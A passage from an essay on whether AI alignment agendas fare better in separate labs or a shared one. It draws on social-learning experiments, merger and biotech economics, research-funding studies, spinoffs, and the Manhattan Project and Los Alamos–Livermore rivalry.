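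Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student had 72 attempts at mixing three ingredients. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient that made better mixtures possible, and students could progress this way along either of two paths. To get beyond the third step, a student had to combine the third new ingredients from both paths.

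After every attempt, each student in 12 of the groups saw what the other five had made. In the other 12 groups, students worked in pairs and, for the first 36 attempts, saw only their partner's remedies. After that, individual students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts at a time.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but none of the 12 found both of the ingredients needed for the fourth step. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both and combined them. In almost 70 percent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. A fully connected group therefore soon settled on one path, where the rewards were already high enough to make starting the other seem not worthwhile. These groups stopped improving their remedies after only 35 attempts on average.

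However, dividing people up did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path. Separate alignment labs can also end up pursuing the same approach.

In a third experiment, *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), data scientists competed in 16 contests to find better solutions to complex statistical modeling problems. This task is closer to AI research than looking for a spot on a map. The groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. But participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than their current one, which makes it easier for a well-connected group to get stuck.

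### What could explain the clash?

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the difference between the tasks. On the map, a player could jump from any spot to any other, so a group stuck in a mediocre area could escape with one lucky guess. In the remedy game, nobody could guess their way to the fourth step, because they had to have gone down both paths first.

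In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated ten networks and found that groups can do better with either fast or slow communication, depending on the rule people use to learn from one another.

Some alignment work resembles the map. If one team finds a better setting for training a probe, any other team can try it the next day, so quick sharing seems clearly good. Developing a whole agenda depends more on earlier steps. Interpretability researchers, for instance, need tools, data and trained people before they can attempt harder projects, and a field that dropped the agenda early could not recover it with one good guess. If a safe system will need parts from several agendas, as the previous section suggested it may, the remedy game is the better guide, and it gives the strongest experimental argument for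 keeping groups apart for a while.

That argument is still much weaker than it looks. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that players could only progress by combining the two paths, and nobody knows whether alignment research works that way. Players could also learn another pair's discovery just by looking at it. Derex and Boyd note that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups innovate more slowly and are more likely to lose what they know.

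### Copying less without hiding results

Most of these studies treat a connection as a chance to copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also models cases where two people work together and find a solution that neither would have reached alone. In its simulations, groups that only copied their better performers often did worse than the same people would have done independently. Groups that mostly copied did better in networks where information spread slowly, while groups that mostly collaborated did better in well-connected networks.

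The order of collaborating and copying also mattered. In some simulations, groups collaborated for the first few of ten rounds and then copied. *Copy or collaborate?* reports that with even one round of collaboration at the start, a fully connected group did better than a group arranged in a line, both in its best solution and on average. This is a point in favor of sharing a lab, provided that the teams work together. Two teams that read each other's weekly results and gradually adopt whichever approach looks better are copying, even if they share a lab.

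Researchers can also compare notes less often. *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) simulated communities of 100 researchers searching among about a million possible approaches. Members of some communities copied the best approach they could see, while members of others picked at random among the approaches that beat their own. The communities that picked at random were slower but usually ended up with a better approach, including in every setting where researchers compared notes no more than every other round. They also stayed accurate as the number of connections grew, while the communities that copied the best became much less accurate.

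It is hard to get researchers to volunteer to explore approaches that seem second-best. When Wu mixed the two kinds of researcher in one community, those who copied the best approach did better early on and later benefited from what the others had explored. A junior researcher who needs results this year has little reason to pick the second-best idea.

### An employer's boundary is a different thing

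The links in these studies' networks represent who sees whose results, which depends only partly on who employs whom. One lab can keep two teams apart for six months and then have them compare results. Amodei's team at OpenAI kept much of its work private from colleagues, and ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the same particle collider, kept their analyses independent. But separate labs can publish everything as soon as it is finished and hire each other's staff, which brings them close to a complete network. So evidence that sparse communication helps does not by itself show that rival groups should have separate employers.

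Still, the head of a lab can order two teams to share their results on a certain date, while usually nobody can order two competing organizations to do so, and each may prefer to read the other's work without publishing its own. Wu and O'Connor describe a model in which a small group of industry scientists keeps its results private but learns from everyone else's. The rest of the community sees less evidence, so it spends longer exploring methods that look unpromising. The secretive group benefits from that exploration and tends to reach the truth more often, but the others gain nothing. A lab's private reasons for secrecy are therefore a poor guide to what would help the field.

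Distrust between labs could help a little. In another model that Wu and O'Connor discuss, two groups that moderately distrusted each other's evidence kept more methods in use and learned better than groups with full trust, but strong distrust did harm. It is hard to say whether labs whose founders parted on bad terms distrust each other moderately or strongly.

In a shared lab, the manager sees every team's results even if the teams never see each other's, much like the researcher at the center of Zollman's wheel. The manager also controls the budget, so one unlucky batch of results can end a project. A lab that wants the benefit of isolation would have to promise each team people and compute for a fixed period, or agree in advance how much bad evidence it takes to close a project. An outside funder could make the same promise to separate groups. Wu and O'Connor think having funding bodies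 coordinate research topics is among the more promising ways to keep a field diverse, and they consider many of the other mechanisms in the models impractical or unethical.

Teams should probably share some results quickly, whether or not they work in the same lab. In Zollman's model, a researcher who uses the worse method only succeeds slightly less often. But if an alignment team discovers that a safety method fails on capable models, and another lab is about to release a model that depends on it, a few months of silence could do far more damage than a premature consensus. Teams could report such a failure the same day and still withhold their opinions about which agenda is winning.

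## What happens to research when a firm's boundary moves?

When two companies merge, their researchers come under one management, but at first they are the same people working on the same projects. Mergers are common, and companies leave records of their research in patents and, for drug developers, trial results. Economists have used these records to measure how research changes when the employer changes, but nobody has comparable data for alignment.

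### Two predictions about headquarters

When a firm can't fund all its projects, headquarters has to divide the money among them, a process economists call an internal capital market. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) argues that headquarters, unlike a bank, can take money from one project and give it to another because it controls the projects. He calls this "winner-picking". A firm that can't raise more money can still gain by moving what it has to a better project. Stein's model implies that this may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects.

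The best economic argument for a mixed lab is probably that one management can watch three agendas, see which is making progress and move chips to it the same week, which nobody can do across competing companies. A large firm can also protect projects from trouble outside. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, find that US conglomerates (firms with divisions in several industries) shifted resources between industries in response to shocks to the financial sector.

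The opposite prediction assumes that researchers know more about their own project than headquarters does, especially if the project is novel. If they could lose their budget over a discouraging report, they have a reason to soften it. Managers who realize this may become reluctant to start novel projects because they can't trust the reports on them. Conventional work is easier to check, so it gets the funding. Brusco and Panunzi add that division managers have less reason to work hard if headquarters may later move their funds elsewhere.

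Headquarters can also be too generous to weak divisions. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, examine why firms might spend too much on some divisions and too little on others. In a lab, this could mean giving every alignment team the same number of chips to avoid arguments. An equal split isn't obviously a mistake in alignment, since a field that needs only one approach to work can gain by putting some people on a less promising one. But a lab that splits its chips to avoid arguments will find the right split only by luck.

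### Mergers that fell through

Simply comparing conglomerates with other firms would not show which prediction is right. Conglomerates may tend to buy firms that have already developed their one big idea, which would make them look bad at research, or firms that are about to have one, which would make them look good.

Seru (2014), in *Firm boundaries matter*, avoided this problem by comparing firms acquired in friendly mergers with firms whose friendly mergers fell through. Using news articles, he kept only the failed deals that seemed to have collapsed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. If he judged the reasons correctly, chance more or less decided which firms were acquired. He then compared how the two groups' patents changed after the deals, measuring the scale of a firm's research by its number of patents and its novelty by the average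 number of citations each patent received from later patents.

The novelty of the acquired firms' research fell by about 60 percent relative to the firms whose deals failed, and the acquired firms also produced fewer patents. The fall in novelty came from diversifying mergers, in which the buyer operated in other industries. Seru found no such change when buyer and target were in the same line of business. The fall was larger when the buyer already had an active internal capital market, as one would expect if competition for headquarters' money caused it.

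Seru saw no similar gap for same-industry mergers. He uses this to answer the objection that the acquired firms look worse only because investor pressure made the firms left without a buyer work harder, since that pressure should also have affected firms whose same-industry mergers failed.

The larger change at the acquired firms was among the inventors who stayed, where the impact of an average inventor's work fell by more than half. Many inventors left after the deals, but at about the same rate in both groups, so losing their best people was not the main reason the acquired firms did worse. This matters for alignment because people tend to judge a lab's treatment of its researchers by who resigns, and on Seru's evidence, an agenda could decline a great deal while almost everyone working on it stays.

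The buyers seem to have moved some of the novel work to outside firms. They formed more alliances and joint ventures after the mergers, and about 40 percent of the fall in novelty occurred in cases where the buyer later did so. Seru found no difference between the two groups in market or accounting performance. He also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to have decentralized R&D budgets. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a common owner does less damage to novel research when headquarters doesn't control all of the R&D budget.

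*Come Together* (Alfaro, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that ownership and control are separate choices. An owner can decide whether to delegate each problem based on who is best placed to solve it. A frontier lab could therefore own an interpretability team and still let the team decide how to use its chips. But an owner who delegates control can usually take it back.

It is hard to say which of Seru's mergers an alignment lab resembles. Alignment teams at a frontier lab study similar models and can read one another's papers, so the lab looks like a same-industry merger, where he found no comparable fall. But his explanation depends on whether the people who divide the money can judge the work, and an executive who spends most of the day on products and capabilities may judge a novel alignment agenda poorly. Citations are also a worse measure of success in alignment than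 in industry, because researchers can cite and build on a safety method for years even if it will fail on a more capable model.

### What the buyers gained

Koh, Wang and You (2020), in *The Bright Side of Diversification*, ran a similar comparison and confirmed that acquired firms became less innovative. Unlike Seru, they also looked at the buyers. They compared 3,112 completed mergers with 143 failed ones, all announced between 1984 and 2004. In the three years after a deal, the targets of completed mergers fell about four patents a year behind the targets of failed ones. But buyers that completed their mergers pulled nearly 18 patents a year ahead of buyers whose deals failed. Koh and colleagues think that layoffs, relocations and worry about jobs disrupt the acquired firm's research, while the buyer learns from its new division.

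Their explanation is that knowledge moves more easily inside a firm. Researchers at competing companies have good reason not to tell each other much. Selling the knowledge is also difficult, because a customer can't tell what an idea is worth until the seller explains it, and by then the customer already has it. Researchers in different divisions of one company risk much less by sharing what they know.

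The benefit varied with how the company was organized. When a conglomerate's divisions used closely related technologies, a doubling of R&D spending was associated with 37 percent more patents, compared with 19 percent when the technologies were hardly related. The increase was also 37 percent in conglomerates with a senior executive in charge of technology or research, compared with 27 percent in those without one. Only about 13 percent of the conglomerates had such an executive. Firms with well-coordinated research may differ in other ways, so these figures don't prove that hiring a research chief would help, but they fit the idea that a shared lab is most useful when its teams work together.

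For an alignment portfolio, though, adding up patents can give the wrong answer. Suppose the buyer's 18 extra patents all extend approach A, and the four that the target didn't produce would have been the only work on approach B. The two firms together produce more patents, but as in the earlier example with ten research groups, more work on a crowded approach may add almost nothing, while the first work on a neglected one can add a lot. Koh and colleagues found that conglomerates did not seem to file more patents in technology classes that were new to them. So Koh and colleagues and Seru could both be right, because a merger may increase the total amount of research and still reduce the number of different things that people try.

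Competing bids caused 61 percent of the deal failures, so some of the targets that supposedly stayed independent may have gone to another buyer. That makes it harder to tell from this comparison how independence affected them.

### Firms with only one drug

A separate organization built around one agenda has the opposite problem. Because it has nothing else to work on if the agenda fails, its leaders may keep going when they should stop.

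Drug companies face this decision repeatedly. They first give a new drug to a few people in a Phase I trial, mainly to test whether it is safe. Phase II trials are larger and also test whether the drug works. Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients and cost far more. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied which firms stop and which continue, using 235 cancer drugs that public companies took into Phase I between 1990 and 2002. Mature firms, most of them large companies with other products and other drugs in development, sponsored 139 of these. Early-stage firms, which had revenues of no more than $30 million and often only one drug in trials, sponsored the other 96.

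Guedj and Scharfstein start with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the firm could get for the drug by giving up now. Shareholders should want the trial if

pX − I ≥ A

But the people running a one-drug company get something else from continuing, such as a job for which they are uniquely qualified. Call this private benefit b. They will go ahead if

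pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose a successful trial would make the drug worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million, and the firm could sell the drug now for $6 million. The trial is worth running if p, the probability of success, is at least 15 percent. If continuing brings the managers a benefit b worth $10 million, they will run the trial whenever p is at least 10 percent. At 12 percent, the expected payoff just covers the cost of the trial, so shareholders would do better to take the $6 million, but the managers run the trial anyway. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b can also represent overoptimism, in which case the managers believe they are doing the right thing.

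Having little cash limits this behavior. At p = 11 percent, the drug's expected value is $22 million. A firm with only $1 million of its own would have to raise $23 million from investors, who would expect to lose money and should refuse. A firm with $30 million in the bank could go ahead without investors.

The results fit these predictions well. Early-stage firms took 61.4 percent of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3 percent for mature firms. In the Phase II trials, tumors shrank in about 6 percent of the early-stage firms' patients and 12 percent of the mature firms' patients. Splitting the early-stage firms by whether they had at least $30 million in cash shows where most of the difference came from.

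| | Mature firms | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |
| Share of all Phase I drugs that got that far | 15.8% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

The early-stage firms with more cash took 31 drugs into Phase II, and only one of them went on to Phase III.

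Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that these firms were making sensible bets on riskier drugs that would have been worth more if they had worked. The two kinds of firm had about equally novel drugs, judged by how many earlier drugs worked in the same way. Early-stage firms' drugs that reached the market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for mature firms' drugs, though only seven early-stage drugs got that far. The difference in tumor response is also less certain than it looks, because in the main comparison it was statistically significant only after Guedj and Scharfstein controlled for other differences between the trials.

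The last row of the table suggests that clinging to weak drugs isn't the only explanation. The firms that gave up on fewer drugs also had fewer reach Phase III. If all the firms had started with equally good drugs and tested them equally well, these firms should have had at least as many reach Phase III as the others. Some may have run short of money, since a Phase III trial cost $86 million on average. Others may have had worse drugs or less skill.

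### Are established firms better at research?

A firm's skill is hard to separate from its willingness to stop work on weak drugs. Two firms might each have ten drugs, five with a 30 percent chance of working and five with a 10 percent chance. If one firm tests only the better five, it expects 1.5 successes, a rate of 30 percent. If the other tests all ten, it expects two successes, a rate of 20 percent. The first firm looks more skillful, although both had the same drugs.

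Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2007), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, tried to separate how choosy a firm is from how good its drugs are, using 3,311 drug projects that began preclinical testing in the United States between 1980 and 1994. In their model, a firm takes a drug into human trials if the drug's chance of approval is greater than D/V, where D is the extra cost of the trials and V is the revenue the firm expects if the drug reaches the market. Commercial conditions such as market size affect this threshold, but the model assumes that once trials begin, only the drug's technical quality decides the outcome. This lets them estimate choosiness and quality separately.

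After these adjustments, established drug companies still did better than newer biotechnology firms, even allowing for the amount and variety of research each firm did. This counts against the common view that small research firms are more creative and suggests that Guedj and Scharfstein's results partly reflect differences in ability, although bad incentives at small firms could lower the measured quality of their drugs too. Biotechnology firms founded before 1988 were more like the established companies in how they chose drugs and how well they did. Some may have learned from experience, but the sample of older firms also leaves out those that failed early.

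Drugs that firms licensed to others were as likely to succeed as drugs they kept. So small firms can apparently discover drugs and pass them to larger firms to develop, without passing on only the weaker ones. This resembles an arrangement in which specialist groups invent alignment methods and frontier labs test them on their own models.

### How far do drugs resemble alignment agendas?

The founder of a single-agenda alignment lab surely has a large b. Their reputation, their payroll and the value of their years of training may all depend on the agenda being right. Generous funding could make this worse, as having more cash apparently did for the one-drug firms.

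But putting the agenda inside a mixed lab solves the problem only if the lab's leaders don't have a favorite. Guedj and Scharfstein see no reason why a senior drug executive would get more private benefit from one drug than from another, but the head of an alignment lab may have spent a career on one of the agendas competing for chips. Only that agenda then gets a bonus of b in the decision, so the bias has moved from the team to headquarters, where it affects every team. It may do more harm there. Like the founder of a single-agenda lab, a manager who clings to a weak agenda wastes money, but the manager can also close down the alternatives.

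Drug companies also have much better evidence to act on. Doctors can measure whether a tumor has shrunk, but Guedj and Scharfstein note that reasonable people still often disagree about what a trial showed. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent measure. Without a reliable one, a manager who is quick to stop projects will stop good ones as well as bad ones.

Finally, X in the decision rule is what success is worth to the company. A drug company can sell a drug that works. But an alignment finding may be worth a great deal to everyone and little to the company that paid for it, for example if it shows that a profitable kind of model is unsafe. A mixed lab could reject such a project under a rule that makes sense for drugs, and so could a single-agenda company that has to satisfy investors.

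This makes persistence look less foolish in alignment than in medicine. A company that refuses to drop its only agenda may be the reason anyone is still working on it. However, a regulator can block a weak cancer drug before it reaches the public, while a model that relies on a weak alignment method faces no check as strict before its release.

Guedj and Scharfstein also ask why scientists start companies at all if larger firms are better at deciding what to test. Many scientists do sell their discoveries, but others want to keep control of whatever they discover next, because it is hard to write a contract that would pay them properly for future discoveries. Running their own company gives them a strong incentive both to discover things and to push weak drugs into trials.

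### Time to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He got the grant and spent nearly all his effort on the third, knowing he would lose his funding if he had nothing to show in time. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

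Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso open *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) with this story, then ask whether a more patient funder gets more such work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biomedical researchers for about five years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. Researchers it drops get two more years of funding to wind down. A typical NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a specific project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

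HHMI was more lenient at first, dropping 15.5 percent of researchers at their first review and 28.3 percent of the remainder at their second. Researchers who had achieved more were more likely to pass the second review, but achievement made no clear difference at the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH-style grants. They excluded scientists who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had published before. They moved into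 newer topics and away from their own earlier ones. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave their proposals worse scores.

The flops are the most convincing evidence that HHMI did more than pick people who were about to become stars, since selection alone gives no obvious reason for them to fail more often as well. But selection could still explain some of the gains. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Nintil, a website that reviewed the study, calls the effect "huge" and perhaps too good to be true, and doubts whether the approach would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily the program could expand.

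The one-drug firms with plenty of cash also had time and freedom, yet they wasted both. The difference is probably in what the money was tied to. HHMI funds "people, not projects", which encourages its scientists to explore because they can abandon a bad idea and keep their salaries and laboratories. Money tied to a project may just keep it going, since the head of a one-drug company who abandoned the drug might have no company left.

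HHMI's scientists stayed at their own universities, so an alignment funder could copy HHMI's approach without deciding who should employ the researchers. A frontier lab could promise a team people and chips for five years and let it change how it uses them, and a foundation could offer the same to an independent group. According to the economic theory behind the study, a funder may need to commit to keeping someone on after a bad start, even when it would rather not. A lab has more trouble making that promise credible, because a lab under commercial pressure will often have other uses for the chips.

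The delay is a more serious problem. The two groups' output stayed similar for three years after the appointments, and HHMI's scientists produced more only after four or five. The models that alignment researchers study may be out of date by then.

### Why colleagues come to agree

Rival ideas may also disappear because a firm stops employing people who hold them. Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* argues that two processes make colleagues' beliefs more alike. People prefer to work with others who share their assumptions, because they can trust those colleagues to make decisions they themselves consider right. People who work together also learn from the same experiences, so their beliefs converge over time.

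People in a firm can come to share beliefs without anyone intending it. In the later published version, Van den Steen shows how this can happen through hiring, through applicants choosing firms they agree with, and through managers deciding what everyone learns about together. The effect is stronger among more important employees. It is also stronger in older and more successful firms, provided that the manager holds strong views and the staff have real decisions to make. Shared beliefs can survive as employees come and go.

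Many frontier labs closely fit that description. A mixed lab might start with three agendas and, after its leaders spend several years hiring people they trust, end up with one agenda and a few projects that resemble the other two. Agreement inside the lab would then be weak evidence that the agenda is right.

People who share beliefs need less supervision and spend less time on internal politics. But Van den Steen argues that, from an outsider's point of view, firms on average invest too much in making their people alike. He derived this result from theory, not from data on laboratories. It suggests that a field of separate labs could be more varied than one large lab, even if each separate lab is very uniform, provided the labs start from different beliefs. If they all hire from the same few places, each could become uniform in the same way.

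### When the firm says no

People who can't persuade their employer sometimes leave and compete with it. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, collected histories of leading car, semiconductor and laser companies founded by former employees of other firms in the same industry.

Roy Chapin and Howard Coffin, the head of sales and chief engineer at Olds Motor Works, proposed a new four-cylinder car and left to build it elsewhere when the owners withdrew support at the last minute. The laser maker Spectra-Physics looked into miniaturizing one of its lasers and decided against it. A research manager who thought this was a mistake left to help found Uniphase, whose small lasers made hand-held scanners possible. At Fairchild Semiconductor, the head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits, and two groups left to make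 them. Moore left a few years later to co-found Intel, after Fairchild had trouble turning its new technology into products.

In these cases a boundary between firms gave an idea a second chance. Klepper and Thompson also report that, across many industries, spinoffs do better than most other new companies, and that the best firms produce the most spinoffs. Spinoffs are more common around the time another company buys the parent, especially a company from outside the industry. This fits Seru's finding that research suffers when the new owner comes from another industry, and his explanation that headquarters has trouble judging the work. Seru also found that inventors left acquired firms at the usual rate, which is compatible with more spinoffs because a handful of founders would barely change that rate.

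Klepper and Thompson turn this into a model. A firm chooses a strategy, a number x, and the firm's value falls with the square of the distance between x and the best strategy, which nobody knows. Each manager estimates the best strategy, and the firm adopts a weighted average of the estimates. A manager leaves when the squared difference between their estimate and the firm's choice is at least k, the cost of starting a new firm.

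Suppose three managers think the best strategy is 2, a fourth thinks it is 8, and all have equal influence. The firm chooses their average, 3.5. That is 4.5 away from the fourth manager's choice, a squared difference of about 20, so the manager leaves if k is 16. If the firm gave the fourth manager 40 percent of the influence, it would choose 4.4, the squared difference would drop to about 13, and the manager would stay.

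If a firm's managers all knew how good each other's evidence was, their estimates would converge and nobody would leave. Klepper and Thompson get lasting disagreement by assuming that one manager has better information and the others don't realize it, so in their model the person who leaves really is better informed. Other economists explain such departures by assuming that people are overconfident, in which case leaving is no sign of having a better idea. In alignment, it would be very hard to tell whether someone left because they were better informed or because they were overconfident.

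The case histories have a similar bias. Klepper and Thompson chose mostly leading companies, so employees who left with a bad idea and went bankrupt are largely missing. Many of the disputes weren't about technical ideas. Some were about patents, stock options or who was in charge. Anthropic's founders likewise left OpenAI mainly over trust and control. *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) points out that many new companies began because a firm was abandoning an old technology that some of its employees still believed in. When Xerox gave up on one type of laser, for example, some of its technical staff founded a company to keep making it. An alignment agenda that a frontier lab drops could survive in the same way.

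Whether it does depends largely on k. Founders in the car and semiconductor industries could rarely fund their own companies and had to find investors, suppliers or customers who believed in them. For a theorist with a rejected agenda, k might be a few salaries. For a team that needs to retrain frontier models, it could be billions of dollars, and most such teams will stay or give up the idea. Departures will therefore tend to preserve agendas that are cheap to pursue, which may not be the most valuable ones.

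## How did rival teams fare in other large research programs?

A dissenting team that needs billions of dollars will rarely find investors, but governments have sometimes funded one. The United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952, partly because a leading physicist had fallen out with the first. Governments also funded rival methods in the wartime atomic bomb program, two competing detectors at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, and one side of the race to sequence the human genome. These cases are old enough to assess what the extra teams added.

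| | Uranium enrichment, 1942–45 | Los Alamos and Livermore, from 1952 | ATLAS and CMS at CERN | Human Genome Project and Celera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | US government | US government | Mostly public agencies in many countries | Public agencies and a charity; Celera's investors and subscribers |
| Who controlled the budget | One Army general | Atomic Energy Commission | Each collaboration and its funders, with CERN's approval | Each side separately |
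| What they shared | Uranium, passed from plant to plant | Results of failed tests | The accelerator, theory and some software | Public data, which Celera could use |
| What they duplicated | Plants with the same purpose | Design staff and computers | Detectors and analyses | Much of the sequencing |
| What came of it | Enough uranium for one bomb | Smaller warheads and expert critics | Two measurements of the same particle | Two drafts in 2000, one with restricted access |

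### Three plants for one bomb

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs, so the Manhattan Project had to find a way to concentrate it. In May 1942 a committee was considering gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation and a nuclear reactor, which would make plutonium instead. According to Gosling in the US government's official history, the committee could not identify a front-runner, so it recommended pushing all four as fast as possible. It wanted full production plans for every method, because money was plentiful and the outcome of the war might depend on success. This went further than Nelson's later advice to planners, which was to run projects in parallel through the cheap early stages and then choose.

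General Leslie Groves, who took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, could change what each plant was for. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was meant to enrich uranium to bomb grade, but by late summer 1943 it still had no working barrier, the porous material that the uranium gas had to pass through. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, K-25 then got the smaller job of partly enriching uranium for Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, which doubled in capacity.

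A third plant, S-50, used liquid thermal diffusion. Groves's project had largely set this method aside, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, learned of Abelson's progress and suggested using the method to prepare uranium for the other plants. So even this very centralized program relied on a method that a separate organization had continued to develop.

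According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, when all three plants were running, S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9 percent. K-25 raised it to 1.1 percent, and later to 7 and then 23 percent as more of the plant opened, and Y-12 raised it up to 90 percent. Even S-50's small increase meant that the uranium contained about a quarter more uranium-235 than the same amount of natural uranium, and at 7 percent it contained nearly ten times as much. The Department of Energy notes that all three plants were needed to produce enough enriched uranium for the war's only uranium bomb.

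Competing companies would have struggled to feed one plant's output into another, as the Manhattan Project did. K-25's builders had to accept a lesser role, and one of Groves's officers had to coordinate a complicated schedule of which plant fed which. Having one manager is a real advantage if a safe AI system needs parts from several agendas.

A project that relied on K-25 alone would probably not have had a uranium bomb by August 1945. No one can know whether Y-12 alone, given all the money, could have produced one by then. Either way, the United States would still have had the plutonium bomb it dropped on Nagasaki. The three methods also coexisted only briefly. S-50 closed within weeks of the war's end, and by the end of 1946 gaseous diffusion had replaced electromagnetic separation for making bomb uranium.

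### Teller leaves Los Alamos

Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, was less willing to pursue competing approaches. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, Bethe (1982) recalls that the whole laboratory had to agree on one or a very few main lines of work if it was to help win the war. Bethe led the laboratory's theorists. One of them, Edward Teller, declined to take charge of detailed calculations for the main design and spent long hours discussing alternatives. Bethe eventually relieved Teller's group of work on the wartime bomb, and British physicists helped take over that work.

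Teller was eager to build a hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the country to try. That year Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, took it upon himself to check calculations that Teller's group had made in 1946, and found that they were wrong. Catching this mistake required a colleague with some freedom, but not a rival laboratory.

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller came up with a different design that worked. Los Alamos was fully committed to it by the end of that summer, but Teller left anyway. By Bethe's account, he wanted an earlier test date and disliked some of the people he would have to work with. Bartman (2024), in *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos*, adds that Teller felt Bradbury, the laboratory's director, had given him too little authority over the hydrogen bomb program. Like Anthropic's founders, he left a lab that was already using his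 ideas, for reasons that had a lot to do with trust and control. Bethe isn't neutral, since he worked at Los Alamos and had hoped that hydrogen bombs would prove impossible.

Teller then campaigned for a second laboratory. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, argues that the quarrel only partly explains its founding. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, was already building a giant accelerator at a site in Livermore. He also had a group of young physicists who had done well at a 1951 weapons test. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had been the leading opponents of a second laboratory, and both later testified that the combination of site and physicists had persuaded them. Lawrence's existing site and staff also made a rival laboratory cheap to start. Livermore opened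 in September 1952 with 123 people, about 50 of them still in Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000.

Even then, the two laboratories were only partly separate. They had different directors and designers, but the Atomic Energy Commission funded both and the University of California ran both, so neither had to find a new investor or customer.

### Three failures and a submarine warhead

Livermore's first nuclear test, in March 1953, failed so badly that more than half of the 300-foot tower under the device was still standing. The second, 11 days later, failed too. In 1954 the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, Koon, yielded 100 kilotons instead of the expected megaton.

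According to *Koon* (Physics and History, 2020), Livermore's device grew out of Teller's older hydrogen bomb concept, even though the newer one had already worked. Independence had let Livermore test an idea that Los Alamos had good reason to drop. Bradbury complained to the commission that "brilliant new ideas have not appeared" and suggested putting Livermore under Los Alamos for weapon design. The physicist Isidor Rabi, chair of the commission's advisory committee, called Livermore's work "amateurish" and also wanted the lab in only a supporting role.

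The commission kept the laboratories separate. By 1954 Livermore had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, twice the previous year's. Hacker finds that the failures hardly affected its growth.

The decision not to let Los Alamos supervise Livermore, as Bradbury had wanted in 1954, soon looked better. In the summer of 1956 the Navy was studying whether submarines could carry a small one-megaton warhead. Teller recalled that everyone at the meeting, including the people from Los Alamos, said it could not be done in the near future, and that he then promised Livermore would deliver it in five years. The first submarine armed with Livermore's Polaris warheads went to sea in 1960.

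Teller was obviously proud of this story, but Los Alamos's own magazine partly supports him. Bartman quotes the laboratory historian Nicholas Lewis, who says that Los Alamos "started falling behind" when the two laboratories began designing warheads for long-range missiles. Bradbury thought the military should adapt to the weapons Los Alamos built, while Livermore worked closely with the armed forces on what they wanted. A chief of staff at Livermore, quoted by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002), traces the small, light designs of most later US strategic weapons to Polaris. Los Alamos might have developed such designs without a rival, but we can't tell how much later.

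The rivalry probably did less for the first hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos finished the theoretical design in June 1952 and tested the device on November 1, only two months after Livermore opened. Washington Monthly reports that historians think competition between the two laboratories produced the bomb sooner, which is hard to believe given those dates. The threat of a rival may have sped up the work before Livermore opened. Bethe thought it slowed the work, because the leading scientists lost valuable time answering Teller's campaign. But in a note he added in 1982, he wrote that Livermore had since contributed greatly and that the two laboratories complemented each other.

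### When the decisive test went away

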